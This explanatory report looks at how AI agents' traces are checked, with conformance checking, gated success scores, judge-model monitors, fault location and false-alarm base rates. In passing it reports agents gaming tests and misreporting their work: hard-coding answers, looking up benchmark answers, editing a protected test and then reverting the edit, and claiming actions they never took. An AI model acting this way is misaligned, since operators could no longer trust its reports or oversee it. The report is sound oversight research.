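| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace** | message | date check | – | refund | verification | reply |
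| **Model** | message | date check | verification | refund | – | reply |

The two mismatches are a missing verification where the model requires one and a verification where the model has none. Another alignment also has two mismatches but treats the refund as the misplaced step. The method therefore shows that the order was wrong, but not which step was misplaced.

A common formula for fitness divides the number of mismatches by the largest number possible and subtracts the result from 1. The largest number possible is the number of events in the trace plus the number of steps in the shortest permitted run. Here fitness is 1 − 2/(5 + 5) = 0.80. The formula gives strange results for other runs.

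| Run | Mismatches | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Every step in a permitted order | 0 | 1.00 |
| Never verifies the customer | 1 | 0.89 |
| Forgets to reply | 1 | 0.89 |
| Verifies the customer after paying | 2 | 0.80 |
| Checks the date nine times | 8 | 0.56 |

A harmless run that repeats a lookup gets the worst score, and skipping verification counts the same as forgetting to reply. The shop can correct this by allowing repeated lookups in the model and giving some mismatches more weight. If skipping verification counts ten times as much as any other mismatch, the fitness of the run that skips it falls from 0.89 to 0.44. But the score then depends on a weight that somebody has to choose.

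Elkoussy and Perez adapted conformance checking to AI agents. Their compliance score is the weight of the unbroken rules divided by the weight of all the rules. They tested seven models on procedures with loops, branches and up to 50 required tool calls. Without enforcement, average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, and every model did worst at keeping the overall order of steps. The tools in these tests only did arithmetic, so the scores may not carry over to a real shop.

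*Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) uses ordinary software traces as the event log and says many companies already collect suitable data. However, many alignment techniques examine one trace at a time, and *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) notes that they can't expose deviations that arise between cases. For example, if two runs each refund the same kettle, both could fit the model perfectly and the duplicate refund would be missed.

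For the refund agent, fitness is therefore more useful for summarising 10,000 runs than for deciding whether to stop one of them. A strict rule protects better against an unverified payment.

### When to check and how to respond

| Time of check | What it can detect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | A refund without verification, or above the limit | Can't use the result of the action; adds a delay to each call |
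| During a run | Repeated calls, growing costs, suspicious data from a tool | Can't reverse earlier calls |
| After the run | A missing confirmation, poor fit with the whole process | Can only limit damage or prevent the next case |

The shop can use the same rule at more than one of these times. Xiao and colleagues prove that checking before each action and checking the finished trace give the same result for any prohibition whose violation no later step can repair, as long as the rule's assumptions about the agent's surroundings hold. This covers the rule that verification must come before a refund, but not a requirement to confirm each refund by email, because the agent might still send the email at any point before the run ends.

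Checks during a run suit limits on running totals, such as spending. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes two ways to enforce these limits. The operator can tell the agent how much of its budget remains, though the agent may ignore this information, or the surrounding software can halt the agent between actions.

When a check finds a deviation, the mildest response is to log it, which doesn't interrupt the customer. The system can also alert an employee, who may respond too late. It can pause the run until an employee decides whether to approve the action, or block the action and send the agent a message stating what is missing. For example, Xiao and colleagues' checker can reject a refund with a message that the agent must check the policy first. The agent can then check the policy and try again, and the customer still gets the £40.

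Elkoussy and Perez found that compliance depended on how their system responded to violations. In one setting, the system blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, with the largest rise, from 0.60 to 0.87, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In another setting, the system ended the run after three violations of the same rule. This was the worst of the three settings for four models, and compliance for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell to 0.53. The first setting would be too lenient for refunds, because an agent could still pay a stranger by repeating the call.

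Stopping an agent can do damage. If the refund agent has marked the kettle as returned but has not yet paid, halting it leaves the customer with neither the kettle nor the money. The shop then has to finish the refund or undo the first step. It can easily restore a database entry if it has kept the old value, but it may be unable to recover money that a stranger has withdrawn.

A shop that blocks forbidden actions also has to keep measuring its agent's behaviour. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that enforcing a rule is different from certifying how often an agent meets its contract. The checker may block every unverified refund while the agent gets steadily worse at softer requirements, such as explaining a refusal.

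The Australian Government requires its agencies to monitor AI agents but leaves most of these choices to the agencies. Under statement AGT.8 of its standard, agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment, and must test and monitor the whole system. In the standard's example, an agent is not allowed to delete emails, audit logs or datasets, and the agency should monitor it closely to make sure it keeps to its permissions.

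Agencies are also advised, but not required, to set up a "control tower", a central layer for overseeing which agents are running and their risks, security, costs and compliance. The more specific measures, such as alerts, audit trails and automated responses to incidents, appear in lists of what monitoring or a control tower "may include". AGT.8 doesn't require a particular error rate for monitors or a check before each action.

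### Missing rules, unwritten norms and private data

Critics object that somebody has to write a rule before a program can check it. Elkoussy and Perez accept that their method moves the work from labelling correct answers to writing constraints, and that in practice writing them takes experts in the field. They also warn that an agent can get a high score by complying perfectly with a harmful procedure.

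Defenders can reply that the shop can start from the refund policy it already has for its human staff. A language model can translate the policy into formal rules, and Xiao and colleagues have each formula translated back into ordinary language for a person to review. They tested only rule libraries that people had inspected, so their results don't show that translation is safe without human review. The shop can also test a new rule on stored traces before enforcing it, to see how many legitimate refunds it would have stopped.

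Developers also improve rules after failures, but slowly. Huo and colleagues observe that developers may inspect trajectories while debugging but rarely turn what they find into automated tests. Rules written after known incidents can also fit those incidents too closely, a risk that *AgentSpec* and *AgentBouncer* acknowledge.

The objection about unwritten norms is harder to answer. An agent can verify the customer, check the date, pay the right amount and still be rude or pressure an elderly customer into accepting a voucher instead of money. No rule about the order of tool calls would catch this. Judge models can read the conversation, and statistical baselines can flag unusual runs without a specific rule, but both make errors. Rules work best where the agent can do serious damage only through a few tools, as with refunds. They are much less useful for open-ended research, as Ouchi's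 theory would predict.

Finally, detailed traces contain private data. To prove that the agent verified the same customer it paid, the shop has to record something that identifies the customer, and the conversation may mention an address or an illness. OpenTelemetry leaves such content out by default, partly for this reason. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace. The shop could also replace each customer's name with a code, or run the check as the call happens and keep only the result. But keeping less data limits what the shop can investigate later. For example, it can't test a new rule on last month's refunds if it stored only the results of the old checks.

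## How often a correct output hides a broken rule

The case for watching behaviour depends partly on how often successful runs break rules, as the refund agent does when it pays the right customer without doing either check. In tests by Cao and colleagues, 27–78% of successful runs failed at least one check of how the agent handled the task. But over half of the faults they found in the airline runs were false statements, which someone could find in the output without looking at the agent's steps.

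### Four consistency checks and a gate

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of *τ-bench*. GPT-4.1 played the customer, and each agent attempted every task four times. A run succeeded if it met the benchmark's own criteria, mainly that it left the database in the target state.

GPT-5 then served as the judge model, reading each run's full transcript, the company's policy and the expected solution to make four comparisons. The table shows examples of these comparisons for the refund agent.

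| Check | What the judge compares | A failure by the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | It pays £40 without verifying the customer. |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and the agent's statements about it | It tells the customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days. |
| Data faithfulness | The data from the tools and the agent's statements about them | It tells the customer that the kettle cost £45. |
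| Execution consistency | The agent's claims about its actions and the actions themselves | It tells the customer that the refund is on its way, but has paid nothing. |

The judge also scored whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered the customer's direct questions. Each of the six scores is either 1 or 0, and so is task success. The gate multiplies all seven:

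gated success = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × data faithfulness × execution consistency × wishes respected × questions answered

A single zero makes the product zero, so a run counts only if it completes the task and passes all six checks. The judge also scored tone, protection of personal data and use of the right customer's account, but the researchers left these out of the gate because all three agents passed them every time.

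### What the gate removed

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Share of successes removed | Four successes in a row | Four gated successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
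| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In retail, the gate reverses the ranking of Mistral and Kimi. Mistral completed more tasks (0.68 against 0.61), but Kimi had more gated successes (0.27 against 0.16). A shop that compared them on completion rate alone would choose Mistral, even though it failed at least one check in about three quarters of the tasks it completed.

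GPT-5 achieved a gated success in at least one of four attempts on 87% of the retail tasks, but in all four attempts on only 24%. It could therefore handle most of the tasks properly, but not consistently.

The size of these drops depends partly on the number of checks. A run with a 95% chance of passing each of six independent checks passes all six only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). That is close to GPT-5's result, so a removal rate of 27% is compatible with a fairly low error rate on each check. Similarly, a judge with a low false-alarm rate on each check would remove a noticeable share of clean runs.

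### How reliable the flags are

To check the judge, Cao and colleagues used a program to test whether the agent had taken any action missing from the expected solution when the judge flagged an unnecessary call or a forbidden action. It had in 60 of the 67 cases flagged for unnecessary calls and 155 of the 171 flagged for forbidden actions. This is a weak test, because the policy doesn't necessarily forbid an action outside the expected solution. For the other kinds of error, they read a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments and agreed with 134 (89%).

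They also read all 131 airline successes that the gate had removed. They agreed with the judge on 30 of GPT-5's 32, 34 of Kimi's 36 and 60 of Mistral's 63. In one of the false alarms, the judge had misread an explicit refusal as an approval. GPT-5 had about 120 successes in 200 airline attempts, so dropping its two false alarms lowers the share of successes that failed the gate from 27% to 25%, which hardly affects the conclusion.

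All three tests measure the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right) but not its recall (the share of real violations that it flags). To estimate recall, someone would have to read runs that the judge had passed. If the judge missed violations, the true share of successful runs with a broken rule is higher than the gate's figure.

The missing figure matters most for GPT-5, because the judge was the same model. Precision in the manual check was about the same for all three agents, so there is no sign that GPT-5 flagged its own runs unfairly. But if GPT-5 was lenient towards its own mistakes, the check would not find the ones it left unflagged, and its lead over the other two agents may be too large. The change of rank between Kimi and Mistral does not depend on how GPT-5 judged itself. It would probably also hold if some flags were false alarms. If 11% of Mistral's removed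 retail successes were actually clean, and none of Kimi's were, Mistral would rise only from 0.16 to about 0.22, still below Kimi's 0.27.

The gate also gives every violation the same weight. In one run, Mistral told a Gold customer that Gold members get one free checked bag, when the policy allows three or four. In another, it told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69 more, got his agreement, and charged him $209. Both runs score zero. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk, as Rabanser and colleagues did for safety. Without weights, the 27–78% range doesn't show how often a successful run did serious harm.

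The method would also be harder for a shop to use on live traffic, because the judge relied on each task's expected solution as well as a written policy.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Some of the removed successes resulted from flaws in the benchmark. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wanted GPT-5 to cancel a basic economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change the date or add insurance, and then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allows. She agreed, but the program simulating her ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could book. The judge recorded a confirmed booking that the agent never made. The run had passed only because the database was unchanged, and the benchmark would have failed it if GPT-5 had made the booking. GPT-5's one real mistake in this run was trying to transfer her to an employee after she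 had refused a transfer. Four of Mistral's 14 runs with a mismatch between claims and actions also involved the simulator's end-of-conversation marker.

A larger problem is that the target answers may be wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Eight had database or grading errors, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and nine had expected actions that conflicted with the policy. An agent may be able to pass one of those nine tasks only by breaking the policy, and a gate would then remove the success. Cao and colleagues appear to have kept all 50 tasks, since their counts match 200 attempts for each agent. If their version contained the same conflicts, some of the forbidden actions they found may have been actions the benchmark required. This could explain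 why Mistral's listed faults include a forbidden cancellation and a forbidden change of destination, which a database comparison would normally catch.

The flawed tasks also distort ordinary success rates, but in the opposite direction. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded them, an agent's chance of succeeding five times in a row, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Output scores on this benchmark can be too high because successful runs contain violations, and too low because good runs fail on flawed tasks.

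Two further errors affected the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere run to compare agents publicly. On the leaderboard, a general-purpose agent program appeared to do far worse on the airline tasks than one built for them. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces that gap to the grader. The maintainers reproduced this and two other errors from their own records and added disclosures within five weeks.

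The maintainers found the second error themselves. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they had spent about $1,000 testing an agent program from the benchmark's official code before they found in the logs that the program's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test itself. They could not have detected this from the scores alone, and they discarded all the program's results. The fault was in what the researchers had given the agent rather than in how it behaved.

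### Faults that a wider output check could find

A fault is visible only in the path if a run that broke the rule and a run that kept it could leave identical messages and identical records in every system. If their messages or records would have to differ, the fault is in the output, and the scorer missed it by checking too little of the output.

Cao and colleagues list the errors in the 131 airline successes that they read. One run can have several.

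| Kind of error | GPT-5 (32 runs) | Kimi (36 runs) | Mistral (63 runs) | Total | Where someone could find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the policy | 11 | 22 | 25 | 58 | Messages and the policy |
| False statement about data | 2 | 8 | 27 | 37 | Messages and records |
| Claim that doesn't match the action | 7 | 1 | 14 | 22 | Messages and records |
| Wish or question ignored | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 | Messages |
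| Forbidden action or missing check | 13 | 14 | 23 | 50 | Messages or records in some cases, only the path in others |

False statements make up 95 of the 178 errors (53%). The next two rows bring the total to 128 errors (72%) that a scorer should be able to see by comparing the messages with the policy and the company's records. In one of these runs, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. In another, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and found that she had regular status, but still described her as a Gold member in its note to the employee who took over. Both runs passed because the database was right. A scorer who checked the message against the flight schedule, or the note against the customer's profile, would have failed them.

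At most, the remaining 50 errors are faults that can be seen only in the path. Some of these are also visible in messages, such as GPT-5's offers of compensation that the policy doesn't allow. Errors of this kind occurred in at most 13 of GPT-5's roughly 120 airline successes (11%), 14 of Kimi's 96 (15%) and 23 of Mistral's 80 (29%). These figures are a better guide than 27–78% to how often a correct result hid a forbidden step, although they leave out any violations the judge missed.

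Kimi twice made a borderline mistake. The customer had asked for a refund to a travel certificate, the booking system rejected it, and Kimi used a gift card without asking the customer again. The database matched the target exactly. By the test above, this is still a fault in the output, because a proper run would have included one more question to the customer. But a scorer has to follow the conversation to notice the missing question.

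A wider output check probably takes about as much work as reading the trace, because a judge model has to read the whole conversation, look up the records and know the policy. Its main advantage is that it still works when the trace is incomplete, for example when nobody recorded a tool's calls.

The clearest evidence that an output measure can be too narrow comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an agent's code passes if it satisfies a set of automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the non-profit METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents for 95 problems in three projects, and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which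 changes came from an AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had been accepted before. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The reasons included poor style, failure to meet the project's standards, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem.

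The maintainers saw only the finished code, not how the agents produced it, so every fault they found was in the output. The automated tests were too narrow to detect these faults. The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human programmer would. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The 68% figure is a reason for caution about broad output checks in general, since experts judging a whole product disagree with one another more than a fixed test's results vary between runs.

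Kapoor and colleagues found some faults of the same type when they inspected logs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used GPT-5 to search a sample of the logs for shortcuts and dangerous mistakes. Some agents that had to write scientific code or reproduce published results instead hard-coded plausible answers to pass the tests. The code is the output, so a reviewer could spot this by reading it or running it on new data. Other agents booked a flight with the wrong credit card, which a payment record would show.

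An output score can also be too narrow because it treats all failures alike. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same chance of five successes in a row, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An improper refund changes the database, so an airline could find this difference in its records if it counted improper payments separately from other failures.

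### Faults that only the path can show

Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent answered a question from AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, by finding the benchmark's answers online. As with copied GAIA answers, inspecting the output could not reveal this. The researchers checked by hand whether samples of flagged runs deserved their flags, but they did not measure how many cases the judge had missed, because the transcripts are long and complicated, so eight is a minimum.

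A second example comes from *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), which gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven programming problems. Each had a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass, and the agents were told not to modify the tests. In some runs, they also received a false message that a person had authorised them to do so. Zhang recorded every change to the protected files, including those the agent later reversed.

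Agents edited a protected test in three of 202 valid runs, all among the 52 runs with the forged permission. Sol changed the test in two of them. In the third, Gemini deleted the contradictory lines and put them back on its next turn, so comparing the original and final files would not have revealed the edit. Zhang counts this as a violation because Gemini had been told not to edit the test. One reversed edit in seven tasks is far too little evidence to estimate how common such cases are.

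Comparing files measures only part of an agent's output, because a report to a person is also part of what the run delivers. In the same experiment, Fable never touched a protected test, but whether it reported the broken test to a person depended on its instructions. It did so in all 53 runs with Zhang's own strict instructions, but in only 6 of 28 runs with instructions to stop if a test was flawed. An operator who compared only files would not know whether Fable had told anyone about the broken test.

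If the refund agent skips the date check on a recent purchase, or opens a stranger's file and the database doesn't record it, the violation is visible only in the path the agent took. A temporary change can matter too. If the agent pays a stranger and reverses the payment a minute later, the accounts balance in the end, but they wouldn't have if the stranger had withdrawn the money first.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that a fault doesn't matter if it leaves the output unchanged, which they call the "a win is a win" principle. They reply that tests are meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success reached by a shortcut may not survive a small change in the task. This reply is convincing when an agent has looked up the test answers, because real customers' questions have no answer key online. The objection is stronger for an agent already at work. A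 shop that pays a refund to a genuine customer without checking has lost nothing on that refund. The skipped check matters only if the agent would also skip it for a later customer who isn't genuine, because the shop would then lose money.

Many irregularities in an agent's path also predict very little. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they completed the task. Agents were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed when they noticed and repaired a failed call or a missed instruction. A monitor that flagged every failed call would therefore flag nearly every run on those benchmarks, including many in which the agent recovered well.

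### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies scored the same runs with both a wide output check and a full check of the path, so they don't show how much the path check adds. A better experiment would use tasks in which people had checked the target answers and policies for conflicts, and would log everything the agent read as well as what it changed. Three scorers would then assess each run separately. The first would compare the final database with the target, the second would see every message and all the final records but no tool calls, and the third would see the complete trace. The scorers should use a judge model from a different developer than the agent's.

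People would then read a random sample of the successful runs without knowing what the scorers had decided. The sample has to include unflagged runs because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a search for rare and serious incidents should above all avoid missing them. If readers found no violations in 300 unflagged runs, the true rate among such runs would probably be below 1%. Readers would also rate how serious each violation was. The main figure is the share of successful runs with a serious violation that appears in the trace but that the wide output check missed.

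Cao and colleagues could do part of this with runs they already have. They read all 131 airline successes that failed the gate. Also reading the about 165 that passed would give a first estimate of how many violations GPT-5 missed, including in its own runs.

The experiment should also test whether skipped checks lead to wrong outputs. For each task, the researchers would write a second version in which the check matters. In the kettle example, the customer would enter the wrong code, or the purchase would be 31 days old. If the agents that skip the check in the original also pay in the second version, output tests with enough such cases would expose the habit before the shop deployed the agent, without anyone reading a trace. If the agents skip checks only when the refund is due, the flags in the original runs would be accurate but of little use for predicting losses. A mixed result, in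 which an agent wrongly pays in one attempt out of 50, would be the strongest reason to watch the steps of every live run, because a test set of ordinary size would probably miss the error.

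## How accurately behaviour can be judged from its record

A busy agent produces more traces than people can read, so a company can have a judge model read them. The judge can also look for faults that no written rule covers. How well it works depends on whether it has to detect that something went wrong in a run, locate the step at fault, or predict trouble before it happens. A good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of ability at the others.

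### From a trace to a flag

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system Huawei uses on its own agents. It calls a judge model once per run. A long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and Huo and colleagues point out that most of them are irrelevant to any given failure. LiteTrajEval therefore shortens the trace first. A program labels each step as normal, warning or error, using rules that a language model derived from earlier runs. It then replaces repeated text with short references and trims long outputs, starting with the normal steps, until the trace fits into 50,000 characters.

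The judge receives the shortened trace with a rubric, or written scoring guide, that covers progress towards the goal, whether the evidence supports the agent's claims, how the agent used its tools and how it recovered from errors. The judge returns scores, a list of steps that may be at fault, a type for each failure and an explanation. For the refund agent, the rubric would also have to include the shop's rules, because a judge can't apply the 30-day limit on returns without being given it.

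Other systems call a judge many times for each run. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) has a judge score each model call and tool call from 1 to 5 on qualities such as sound reasoning. Further calls look for patterns across the run, such as repeated lookups. A step fails if any of its scores is below a threshold, and by default the run fails if any step does, so false alarms build up. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will fail 26% of sound runs with 30 steps.

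A score also has to lead to a decision. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. Its judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 generated test conversations, but all 220 passed the quality gate, because only a crash or one of a few fixed checks could make a conversation fail. The rubric was also too narrow. It had categories for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice".

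### Detecting that something went wrong

Phan and colleagues tested LiteTrajEval on 73 failed runs that people had already annotated. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it reported at least one faulty step in 69 of them (95%). AgentRx, an earlier system that makes several calls per run, did so in 68, and the status rules without a judge did so in only 34. LiteTrajEval took 24 seconds per run on average and cost $0.42 for all 73, compared with $2.46 for AgentRx. At that price, judging 100,000 runs would cost about $570, or about $150 with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge.

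Every run in this test had failed, so the test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, and a judge that reported a fault in every run would score 100%.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found that an 8-billion-parameter model used as a judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 that were clean. The runs came from a simulated refund desk, where a script correctly verified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, checked eligibility, paid or passed the case on, and replied. Mohammadi then changed one step at a time to create 300 faulty runs, so every run had an exact label. The table shows how many runs a 14-billion-parameter model flagged when it saw only the request and reply, and when it had to check each step. The last column gives the results for a program with eight fixed rules.

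| Runs | Flagged from the reply alone | Flagged after checking each step | Flagged by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a fault that leaves the reply unchanged | 109 | 200 | 150 |
| 50 in which the agent stops too early | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| 50 with an invented promise in the reply | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 clean | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The judge that saw only the reply can't have detected the faults in the first row, because it read exactly the same text in the clean versions of those runs. It still flagged over half of the faulty runs. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean versions that a judge flags from the share of faulty runs that it flags. On these faults the difference is 0 for the judge that saw only the reply and 1 for the judge that checked each step.

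The judge's instructions affected its assessments, as did the evidence it saw. When the same model saw every step but had to assess only the reply, the difference fell to 0.69. The judge that checked each step rarely compared the reply with the trace. In one run, the agent followed the procedure and then told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, but the record showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Eight of the nine invented promises it caught used the same sentence about a voucher.

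Judges may do worse on natural faults than on planted ones. Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 runs. The fixed rules and an outcome check found faults in 13 runs, all cases of stopping too early. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of the 13, although in a rerun it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The seven it passed all ended with a reply that read like a solution. Thirteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, and larger judges may do better.

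A plausible ending can mislead a stronger judge too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked at false successes, in which an agent claims a success that the records don't support. When the strongest judge, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, could flag 10% of runs, it found 13% of the false successes, compared with the 10% that random flagging would have found. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72%, and half of its flags were right. It took about a millisecond per run, while the judge took four seconds. A company would need labelled runs to train such a classifier, and one trained on a particular agent may not work on another.

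### Locating the step at fault

In 2025, judge models were poor at locating faults. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four experts annotated 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that did research or fixed software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for identifying both the location and the type of error.

Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks later ran their own system on the same traces. The operations it flagged contained an annotated error 82% of the time on research tasks and 86% on software tasks. It got both the place and the type of error right for 62% and 64% of its flags. GPT-5.4, the model the system uses, got the place right for only 29% and 7% of its flags when it read each trace in a single call. An error occurs in 575 of the 1,987 recorded operations, so random flags would get the place right about 29% of the time. All these figures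 are precision, so they don't show how many of the 841 errors the system missed.

Phan and colleagues found instead that one call did better than many. In the runs it flagged, LiteTrajEval, which makes one call to GPT-5-mini, listed a step within three steps of the annotated fault in 87 of 105 cases, compared with 51 of 104 for AgentRx. The two findings are compatible if the main problem is the length of the raw trace, which LiteTrajEval shortens before the call. Its score may also be too high, because extra guesses are not penalised. For example, in a run where the agent cancelled a customer's whole order instead of just a garden hose, the annotators blamed step 33 and LiteTrajEval listed steps 31, 33 and 35.

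The second benchmark from 2025 is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The judge has to find the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single call over the whole log found that step in 5% of runs from hand-built teams and 16% of runs from automatically generated ones. Choosing a step at random would find it in 4% and 19%.

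Newer methods trace how an error spreads. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps, mark suspicious steps and follow their effects forward. The model then identifies which correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved a correct table at step 12, overlooked a film in it at step 16, and answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. The table in this section compares DeFA with a single call to the same model, GLM-5.2.

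| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step | Who&When Pro, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call over the whole log | 18% | 69% | 70% | 89% |
| DeFA | 53% | 72% | 80% | 95% |

DeFA's 53% is roughly three times the single call's score, but its advantage almost disappears when an answer within three steps counts as correct. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single call was slightly ahead on that measure (73% against 69%). The more complicated method therefore adds little for an employee who will read the surrounding steps anyway, though it would be more useful to a program that repairs the faulty step automatically. Liao and colleagues' own method found the exact step in about 45% of the 184 runs, but they used GPT-4o, an older model, so the comparison with DeFA doesn't show which method is better.

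Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators injected errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. Deng and colleagues used 300 of them. Injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The labels are also more certain than in the original Who&When, where experts judged which correction would have rescued a run without rerunning it, so some of a judge's errors on that benchmark may be reasonable disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by combining several perspectives and accepting more than one failure-inducing step in a run.

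In both versions of Who&When, the judge starts with a failed run. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro therefore doesn't test whether a judge can raise an alarm during a run without raising too many false alarms. A shop that relied on these scores would still need another way to find the bad refunds.

### Predicting trouble from the opening steps

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can foresee an unethical act from the steps that lead up to it. GPT-5-mini wrote the benchmark's 1,000 short runs in matching pairs, one ethical and one unethical. In one example, a university admissions agent publishes the criteria, changes their weights and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. Each step is normal on its own, but together they prepare the agent to select applicants with ties to certain staff. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical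 one.

The benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. People scored 0.91 on average, although this excludes annotators who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4 scored 0.82, and ready-made safety filters scored between 0.18 and 0.26. Since half of the runs are unethical, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Two of the smaller models scored almost exactly 0.67, and GPT-4o scored 0.61. Scores fell when the monitor saw fewer of the opening steps.

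When a more realistic 8% of runs were unethical, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical runs. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but 65% of its flags were wrong. No model met the researchers' lenient standard of missing at most 25% of unethical runs with at least 70% of flags correct. The 8% is a proxy based on the share of chatbot requests that are malicious.

Letting a monitor reason at length before answering made it worse at identifying unethical runs. The F1 score of Qwen3-30B fell from 0.80 to 0.59. When the model missed an unethical run, it had usually judged each step in isolation or accepted a procedure because it looked official.

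These runs are synthetic and have only five to ten steps, so the scores may not carry over to real agents. The runs also show steps already taken. A judge that sees only a written plan has less evidence, since the agent may change course when a tool returns something unexpected. For refunds, the shop doesn't need prediction, because a program can check for a successful verification just before the payment. Prediction would be more useful for cases like the admissions example, where every step is allowed but the combination is harmful.

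### Why most flags are wrong when violations are rare

Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 requests and commits a serious violation in 100 of them. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the violations. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900 runs, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

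Published precision figures can therefore mislead if violations were common in the test. A judge in *StepShield* (2026) had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-alarm rate. About 60% of its flags were right in a test where 8.1% of runs contained violations. If only one run in 1,000 contained a violation, the same judge would raise about 95 true flags and 5,600 false ones in 100,000 runs, so fewer than 2% would be right. Even Mohammadi's result of no false alarms in 100 clean runs is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, which would mean about 3,600 false flags in the same 100,000 runs.

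A second review can remove many of the false flags. Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,089 flagged traces, confirms 90% of the real violations and rejects 95% of the false flags.

| | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| With a second review | 81 | 50 | 62% | 19 |
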